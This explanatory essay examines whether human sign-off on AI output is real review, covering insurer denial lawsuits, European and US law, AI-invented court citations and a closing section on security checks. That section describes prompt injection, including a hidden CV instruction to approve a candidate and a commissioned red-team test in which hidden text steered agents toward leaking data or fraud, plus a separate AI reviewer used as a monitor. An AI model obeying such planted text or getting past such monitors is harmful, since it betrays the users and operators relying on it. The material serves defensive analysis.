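American health insurers say that a doctor makes every decision to refuse care, even when software has helped prepare the case. If that is true, the software is not the sole check on those refusals. Patients suing UnitedHealth, the country's largest insurer, allege that an algorithm makes the decisions instead. A court settling the dispute has to determine what a doctor must do before a refusal counts as the doctor's decision.

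### A forecast of when the patient should go home

Under Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to Medicare, the government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money when members use less care. One large expense is the weeks that many older patients spend in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays and has a forecasting tool called nH Predict.

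The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and when she should go home. A forecast that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular patient. Suppose 100 similar patients stayed for an average of 17 days, but 20 of them needed more than 25. An insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off those 20 patients more than eight days too soon.

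Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July but stopped on 20 July, when his therapist's notes still described weakness and paralysis. His family say they appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), his estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. They also allege that insurers or judges reverse about 90% of appealed denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

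One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the alleged target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the forecast. If it applied to the average stay, they could keep one patient longer than forecast only by sending another home sooner.

UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about targets and discipline. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nurses and therapists known as care coordinators can approve a stay but can't refuse one. They refer cases they can't approve to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for the patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next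 review.

No court has decided who is right. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth had promised in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court has not yet decided whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The patients have until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

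### Why reversals on appeal are not an error rate

HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, points out that the 90% error rate the patients' lawyers attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so those who do are not a random sample.

According to the newsletter, in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied, and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 120 appeals and 96 wins. The 880 denials that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. The 12% figure also casts doubt on the lawyers' claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal, which they took from a study of Affordable Care Act plans rather than Medicare Advantage plans.

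A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The appeal may include a record that the first doctor didn't have, or the insurer may pay to avoid a hearing, as the patients suing UnitedHealth allege it does. Independent reviewers also rejected appeals from several of those patients. They restored Glennette Kell's coverage in September 2023 but agreed two weeks later that she no longer needed skilled nursing, although by her account she still couldn't walk.

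An extremely high reversal rate still needs an explanation. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite federal inspectors' finding that the insurer reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. The inspectors studied requests from June 2024, but UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the nH Predict forecast for admission requests in May 2023. If so, the refusals came from UnitedHealth's doctors and were not caused by the forecast. Hospitals may have appealed only the clearest mistakes, but a careful first review should have caught those.

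### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

In March 2026, a magistrate judge decided which records UnitedHealth must give the patients' lawyers. The table summarises the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, what its developers wanted it to do, whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who they were | Its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
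| Money | Plans to buy naviHealth to manage this kind of care, and the savings UnitedHealth expected | General figures for revenue and profit |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records and members of its AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in these decisions | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |

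*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's summary, says the court refused the requests about money and staff incentives, but the judge actually granted both in part. The staff records may be the most useful, because source code could show how nH Predict makes a forecast but not whether a doctor felt free to ignore it.

The lawyers could also compare the forecasts with the dates coverage ended. A close match would not prove much by itself, because a careful doctor would often agree with an accurate forecast. The best evidence would come from patients who recovered more slowly than nH Predict had forecast. Doctors who were deciding for themselves should have extended coverage for many of these patients, so if it usually ended on the forecast date anyway, the forecast was effectively the decision.

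### Signatures without review

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit alleging that its PxDx software let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. At that speed, a doctor would sign 360 denials in the six minutes that the fraud analyst in the earlier example spends on one payment. Cigna maintains that it never uses AI to deny claims or care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, but a doctor can't read a medical record in a second even if PxDx is simple software rather than AI.

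A fast denial can be fine when software applies a fixed rule, such as an insurer's refusal to cover a cosmetic procedure. A doctor's signature adds nothing in such a case. But when the decision depends on the patient's condition, a quick signature is misleading because it implies that a doctor has considered that condition.

Software can save reviewers time without making their reviews less careful. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool that UnitedHealthcare approved in 2021. In testing, the tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes, but a doctor or nurse still had to check the main evidence. If the tool saved the reviewer from searching a long record, she could have judged the case as carefully as before.

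UnitedHealthcare tested another tool that year and found that it sped up reviews and increased denials. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This is plausible, but the company saved money on each extra denial, so independent doctors should have checked them. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The timing doesn't show that automation caused the increase.

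Medicare is now testing AI reviews in a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected treatments, including skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies help review the requests, but Medicare promises that licensed clinicians will make every recommendation not to pay, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied claims. If so, a clinician employed by one of these companies could be properly licensed and have plenty of time to review each request, but her employer would still earn more when she refused.

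The foundation sued in March to obtain records about the pilot's safeguards and performance. It hasn't asked the court to stop the pilot. Until those records are public, outsiders can't tell how far they can rely on the promise.

### How AI can shape the outcome before a person looks

Some insurers let software approve straightforward requests immediately and send the rest to a clinician. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that AI doesn't deny the requests but determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in criticising insurers, but a made-up example supports her point.

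Suppose software approves some requests and sends the rest to doctors, who wrongly refuse 10% of the sound requests they see. The software approves 80% of sound requests from city hospitals but only 60% from rural ones, which send shorter records. Out of 1,000 sound requests from each group, doctors see 200 from the city and 400 from rural areas, and wrongly refuse 20 and 40. Rural patients get twice as many wrongful refusals, but an auditor who examined only the doctors' decisions would find that they wrongly refused 10% of sound requests from both groups.

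An insurer can also increase denials by sending more requests for review. The Senate staff found that the number of post-hospital care requests for which CVS required advance approval rose 57.5% between 2019 and 2022, while its membership grew roughly 40%. Its denial rate stayed about the same, so denials per member must have risen by about an eighth without the reviewers becoming any stricter.

The timing of reviews matters too. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage. The patient's chance of losing coverage too soon is then about 14% over three reviews and 26% over six. If nH Predict's forecasts lead coordinators to schedule reviews earlier or more often, the forecasts could change the outcome even if no doctor sees them. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the schedule.

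In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using AI to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials before sending them or to single out patients who were unlikely to appeal, and the doctor who signed a denial might not know how the predictions had been used.

### What European law asks

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law permits or the person explicitly consents to, generally with a right to human intervention. Whether a person's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 therefore depends on what "solely" means.

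The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. In December 2023, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

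The court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and only SCHUFA knew how the score worked.

By the same reasoning, a forecast like nH Predict's could be the decision even though a doctor signed the denial. But the court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A lender who follows an accurate score 95% of the time may still read every application.

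Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that its risk team had investigated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber hadn't shown the team's involvement to be more than symbolic. Uber had not heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts, or shown how well qualified its reviewers were. The ruling makes the company responsible for proving that its review is real, which is sensible because a driver can't see the company's logs.

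The EU's AI Act tries to make reviews effective before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. That requirement is probably the weakest, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial followed many of an AI's mistakes. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

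The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they would probably not cover the bank's fraud model, because the Act exempts software that detects financial fraud from its rules on credit scoring.

### What American states require

Maryland and Nebraska prohibit health insurers from denying care solely on the basis of an AI's determination. An insurer could argue that any human signature satisfies this rule, because the AI did not act alone.

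Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, can deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool involved in the decision must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data, so a forecast based only on six million other patients would not be enough.

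Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial and use independent medical judgement. The director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect in July 2026, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a technology supplier. A doctor who signed denials at one a second would break this law even if every denial was correct. A violation would be harder to prove against a doctor who spent 30 seconds on each.

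Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws would probably not have helped Lokken. Under separate federal rules, AI should not be the sole basis for denying coverage, but those rules also leave open when a person's signature counts as a decision.

### A test for real review

The laws and disputes suggest six questions to ask about a reviewer. If she fails any of the first five, her approval can be meaningless, even if she does well on the others.

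| Question | Records that would help answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does she have enough time for each case? | When she opened and closed each file | Dozens of approvals in a few minutes |
| Can she see the evidence? | Which documents she opened, and what the AI showed her | She sees only a score or a summary |
| Is she competent to judge it? | Her training, specialty and results on test cases | Nobody can say who she was or what she knew |
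| Can she change the result? | Written powers, and cases in which her decision took effect | A manager must approve every disagreement |
| Can she disagree without a penalty? | Targets, pay, evaluations and discipline | Her bonus depends on matching the AI |
| How often does she override the AI, and is she right? | Overrides, plus an independent check of a sample of all cases | The organisation knows only the override rate |

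Average review times can mislead. A doctor who spends two hours on 12 cases and then signs 108 others in a minute averages about one minute per case, which describes neither kind of review. An auditor should look at the time spent on each case and whether the doctor opened the patient's record. A quick approval may still be reasonable when the case is simple, so the auditor should also check whether the doctor slows down for difficult ones.

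The organisation must keep the evidence as it was when the doctor decided. Knight claims that most health plans can show that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can show the exact data and rules that applied at the time. She offers no figures, and her article's producer may benefit from concern about this problem, but the problem is real. If the record has changed since March, an auditor in October can't tell whether the doctor ignored a warning or never saw it. For some decisions, the reviewer also needs to hear from the person affected, as the Uber drivers' case shows.

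Formal authority to overrule an AI is not enough if reviewers are penalised for using it. UnitedHealth's coordinators can approve longer stays on their own, which is a sensible safeguard against wrongful denials. But if the company punished coordinators whose patients stayed longer than forecast, as the lawsuit alleges, many would hesitate to use that power. An organisation can check for such pressure by seeing whether reviewers who often disagree with the AI get lower pay or worse evaluations than equally accurate colleagues who rarely disagree with it.

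A low override rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose three reviewers each receive 10,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a request:

| | Good AI, careful reviewer | Poor AI, careless reviewer | Good AI, reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes corrected | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| New mistakes | 10 | 0 | 990 |
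| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 1,900 | 1,080 |

The first two reviewers both override 1% of recommendations, but one leaves 20 people with a wrong decision and the other leaves 1,900. The third looks the most independent, but she makes a good system much worse. A minimum override rate would encourage her kind of review, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject some recommendations without reading them.

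The override rate becomes useful once the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an independent team investigates a random sample of recommendations and finds that 5% are wrong, while the reviewer overrides 0.5%. Even if all her overrides are right, she corrects only a tenth of the AI's mistakes.

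## Does personal liability make people check? Evidence from the courts

If personal liability makes people check an AI's work, it should do so in court. A lawyer who signs a court filing without reading it risks a fine, her licence and her client's case, while a doctor who does the same with an insurer's refusals may never have to answer for it. The lawyer can also usually look up whether a court case exists in about a minute, and so can her opponent and the judge. Yet by late November 2026, a French researcher had identified 2,334 court decisions about material that an AI had made up.

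### What a lawyer promises by signing

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign every filing. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. People without a lawyer sign for themselves and certify the same things. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), a New York judge held that lawyers break Rule 11 by citing cases they haven't read.

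A lawyer also cannot delegate the duty to check court filings. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes the *LiveVideo* case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. The court treated leftover AI text in one brief as evidence that he had abandoned his duties.

However, a careless lawyer can sometimes escape a Rule 11 penalty. An opponent seeking a penalty must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge can act without being asked, but the judge in *Flycatcher* held that doing so required a finding of bad faith.

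The American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, applied its ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers should understand the limits of the tools they use, and how much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task. Managers should set clear policies for their staff. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own binding rules.

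### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. American case citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page number and a year. This pattern appears many thousands of times in the model's training data, but a particular case may appear only once. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist.

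In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researchers found that models are especially prone to errors about facts that appear only once in the training data, according to Towards AI's *TAI #169*. The researchers also blamed tests that reward guessing, according to the news digest *Anthropic copyright suit settled for $1.5 billion*. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well will guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

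Legal research tools can reduce the problem by retrieving real documents before the model answers, but they don't remove it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that leading tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### From a $5,000 fine to a warning of prison

The first well-known instance was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six nonexistent decisions. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, later recounted that the citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, led to a different case, and that the brief named a real judge as a member of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*.

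When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* says the judge punished them for refusing to correct the mistake as well as for making it.

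The software developer Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes, but two years later he called that assumption naive.

In April 2025, an English High Court judge dealt with five fictitious cases cited in papers filed for Frederick Ayinde, who was suing a London council. His solicitors had called them "cosmetic errors". The judge couldn't establish that AI was responsible, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025).

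In the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges then considered Ayinde's case with another that involved fictitious citations. They warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings. In the worst cases, a lawyer who did so deliberately could be prosecuted for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers involved. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and said that future courts would ask whether they had. A manager who ignores the risk may therefore be held responsible along with the person who signed.

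The warning did not end the problem. By September 2026, a barrister's list had reached 76 confirmed or suspected British cases (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). In November, the *Guardian* reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. According to the report, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

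### The count in late 2026

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 116 cases in May 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, but new cases have become less frequent. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

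Part of this decline comes from a delay in adding cases to the database. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a software vendor, so it gained 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 of its cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The decline may still be real, because the third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first.

Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% false descriptions of real cases and 20% false quotations.

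Penalties for lawyers vary widely. The examples below include two appeals, one described in Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) and the other in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026).

| Case | What the lawyer did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Dec v. Mullin* | Copied two nonexistent cases from another brief, then apologised | A reprimand |
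| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Used AI to write most or all of a brief and didn't verify it | $2,500 |
| *LiveVideo* | Let others file under his login, and AI fabrications continued after the first penalties | Financial penalties, a disciplinary referral and a ban on further motions |
| *Flycatcher* | Cited invented cases in three separate filings | The client lost the case, and the lawyer must pay $38,877.59 |

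The *Flycatcher* penalty is among the heaviest because the judge entered judgment without a trial against the client, a company that had relied on its lawyer to do this work. Most penalties are much smaller. Recorded fines and costs exceeded $1.15 million, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

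The number of cases in the database depends on the number of filings that people write with AI (*N*), the share of those that contain a fabrication (*r*), and the share of fabrications that a court notices and writes about (*d*).

recorded cases = *N* × *r* × *d*

Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% cite an invented case, and courts record half of those. The database gains 100 entries. If people file 40,000 such briefs the next year, only 1% cite an invented case, and courts still record half, it gains 200. The count doubles even though each brief is half as likely to cite an invented case. It would also double if people filed 10,000 briefs again, 2% cited an invented case, and courts recorded all of them.

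Nobody has a good figure for *N*. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on a sample of federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 as containing AI text, and 18% of those from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* adds that detectors are more likely to flag writing by people whose first language isn't English. Complaints are also an imperfect guide because they mainly set out facts, and lawyers tend to cite most of their cases in later briefs.

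The share of fabrications that courts notice is just as uncertain. In July 2025, Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had listed, according to MPR News (2025). In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing lawyers missed the nonexistent cases too. They had little reason to look them up, because the cases supported a legal standard that both sides accepted.

Scientific publishing has better data than the courts. Researchers checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabrications in just over three years, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate of fabrications rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone, from a similar number of papers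 in a wider set of archives. Even a full audit's count depends heavily on how researchers decide that a reference is fake.

### When a judge's own ruling contains inventions

A judge is the last check before a ruling takes effect. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained fabricated material (The Washington Times, 2025).

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and cited statements by four people who appeared nowhere in the case, according to a letter from Senator Grassley (2025). The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order within days. At first he called the mistakes "clerical", according to News From The States. He later said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity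 as a "foundational drafting assistant", MyJoyOnline reports.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research despite a ban in his chambers. He had told staff about the ban in person, and he then put it in writing. Wingate (2025) described a different remedy in his letter to the courts' administrative office, saying that a second law clerk would review every draft and staff would attach printed copies of the cases it cited.

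Wingate's remedy is probably better, because a written ban still depends on staff obeying it. But the copies need to come from a court database, since the lawyers in *Mata* also produced copies of their fake cases. Checking printed cases would also not reveal an invented witness, so someone has to compare the draft with the evidence.

Judges face much less personal liability than lawyers. Federal judges have lifetime appointments, and nobody can normally sue a judge for damages over a ruling. Judges can still face professional consequences. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled a later injunction in Wingate's case and gave the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An Oklahoma state judge has admitted using ChatGPT for research and citing two nonexistent cases in an order. Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads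 Surge* (2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once. A party therefore can't assume that the judge will catch an AI's mistakes.

### Does the threat of punishment work?

The best evidence that liability fails comes from lawyers who ignored a direct warning. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered a lawyer to explain his false citations, and the lawyer's reply contained another one. He then filed a third document that cited another nonexistent case. He had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. A general rule was unlikely to make him check when a direct order from a judge had not.

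But Charlotin's database lists only failures, so it can't show how many people liability has made more careful. A lawyer who fears a fine and deletes an invented case before filing never appears in it. Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves. They have no licence to lose, and many may not know that an AI can invent a case.

The recent decline in new cases is weak evidence that punishment works, because AI models have also improved. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. An analysis that has not been peer reviewed found that new models almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

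Liability may even become less effective as models improve. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and her AI-written brief cites 30 cases. Looking them all up takes half an hour and costs $150, while reading them takes ten hours and costs $3,000. If one such brief in ten contains an invented case, courts catch half of those that do, and being caught costs $10,000, then filing without a check costs her $500 on average. A lawyer who cared only about money would look the cases up but not read them. With a better model that invents a case in one brief in 50, the average cost falls to $100, and she wouldn't even look them up. Most lawyers also care about their clients and reputations, but automation bias, like the financial incentive, makes them less likely to check.

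These court cases are better evidence for having several checks than for relying on liability. In *Mata* and in Wingate's case, opponents who wanted to win found the fabrications. Liability can strengthen that second check by compensating the people who do it. In *Flycatcher*, the $38,877.59 went to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

To find out whether liability makes lawyers check, researchers could compare how often invented cases appear in AI drafts and in filed briefs. They would generate a large set of typical briefs with the models that lawyers use, and count how many cite an invented case. They would then look up every citation in a random sample of real AI-assisted briefs, including those that nobody challenged. If 10% of the drafts and 1% of the filed briefs cited an invented case, lawyers would be correcting about 90% of the affected drafts before filing. If both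 figures fell at the same rate over time, better models would explain the decline. If the figure for filed briefs fell faster, lawyers would be checking more.

That comparison would measure how much people check, but not why. To find the cause, researchers could compare courts with different rules. One American state has recently begun requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. If invented citations fell faster there than in similar states without the rule, the threat of a penalty would be a likely reason. The samples would need to be large. If one brief in 200 contains an invented citation, a sample of 10,000 would include about 50 such briefs, enough to detect whether a rule had halved the number. Comparing lawyers with self-represented people who use the same models would also help, although lawyers are better at checking as well as more afraid of punishment.

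### What it would take to check the reasoning

Software can check whether a case exists, so the threat of a fine isn't needed for this. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. A court could run such a check on every filing and return any brief with a citation that doesn't match. This control would work equally well on filings from careless lawyers or self-represented tenants and on a judge's own drafts.

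Hicks also warns about arguments that "quietly hurt the client", which are much harder to detect. Suppose a landlord is trying to evict a tenant who paid her rent late, and an AI drafts a brief arguing that she withheld the money because the heating was broken. A citation checker would find nothing wrong with the brief, because it cites only real cases and cites them accurately. But the brief also accepts that she received the eviction notice, when her best defence was that the landlord had never sent one.

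| Mistake | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up its name and citation together in court records |
| The quotation is false | Search the opinion for the words |
| The case doesn't support the point | Read the opinion |
| A later court rejected the case | Look up how later courts treated it |
| The brief omits a case that helps the other side | Search again without relying on the brief |
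| The argument gives up a better one | Ask someone who knows the client's facts and goals |

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant had not responded, so no opponent could point out mistakes. Of the 188 cases they studied in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should not have won, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

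An AI assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant documents cut their errors by up to 62% on requirements that involved a long search. Those requirements had a definite answer in the file, but the tenant's best defence depends on what she remembers and what she wants.

Liability is also weaker for bad reasoning than for invented cases. A judge can see at once that a case doesn't exist, but a poor argument based on real cases rarely breaks Rule 11. If the tenant sues her lawyer for negligence, she will generally have to prove that a better argument would have saved her home. A more practical safeguard is for the lawyer to interview the tenant and list the strongest defences before opening the AI's draft. If the missing notice is on the list but not in the draft, the lawyer can catch the mistake while there is still time to fix it.

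## Can an AI check withstand people who try to deceive it? Security decisions

Most of the lawyers in those cases were careless, and few had designed a brief to get past a citation checker. But people deliberately try to get past security checks and can study how they work, so a check's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will stop them.

Suppose an AI screens a company's email and stops 99% of malicious messages in a test. If an attacker sends 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Once the attacker knows which message worked, they can send it to the whole company, and the AI may stop none of the copies. Medical errors don't spread like this, because tumours don't change their appearance in response to what the software misses.

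### How text can steer an AI that reads it

An attacker can also put instructions to the AI in the material it is checking, which is called *prompt injection*. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it has to judge as one stretch of text, so it may follow instructions that appear in the document. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate with no access to the recruiter's system could hide a sentence in her CV telling the model to approve her for interview.

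In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance by David C titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

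Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by marking which text is data, or by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions. Blocking suspicious phrases works less well because an attacker can always reword them. David C advises organisations to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to log failed actions, since attackers usually need several tries. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model. This risk is a strong reason not to make a model the sole check on a payment or login when the person requesting it can write part of what the model reads.

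### Why a second AI may share the weakness

If a document contains a hidden instruction, a second model that reads the document also reads the instruction. Models can make the same errors by accident, and an attacker can look for these shared errors by testing a message on several models before sending it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios in which hidden text was meant to make an AI agent do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud, and ran each scenario ten times. They had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, but 19% still worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the system. With OpenAI's automatic review turned on, 5.8% worked.

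Anthropic's newer models did much better. Only 0.09% of attacks worked on them without extra safeguards, and none worked with Anthropic's automatic review, so models from the same developer don't always share a weakness. But Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI had updated its review system shortly before the results came out. The testers also didn't tune their attacks on the newer models, as a real attacker would. Even without such tuning, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

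A second AI is more useful if the attacker's text can't reach it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this setup in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. A separate AI reviewer receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's reasons for its actions. If a web page steers the agent into sending passwords to a stranger, the reviewer can still detect that the user never asked for this.

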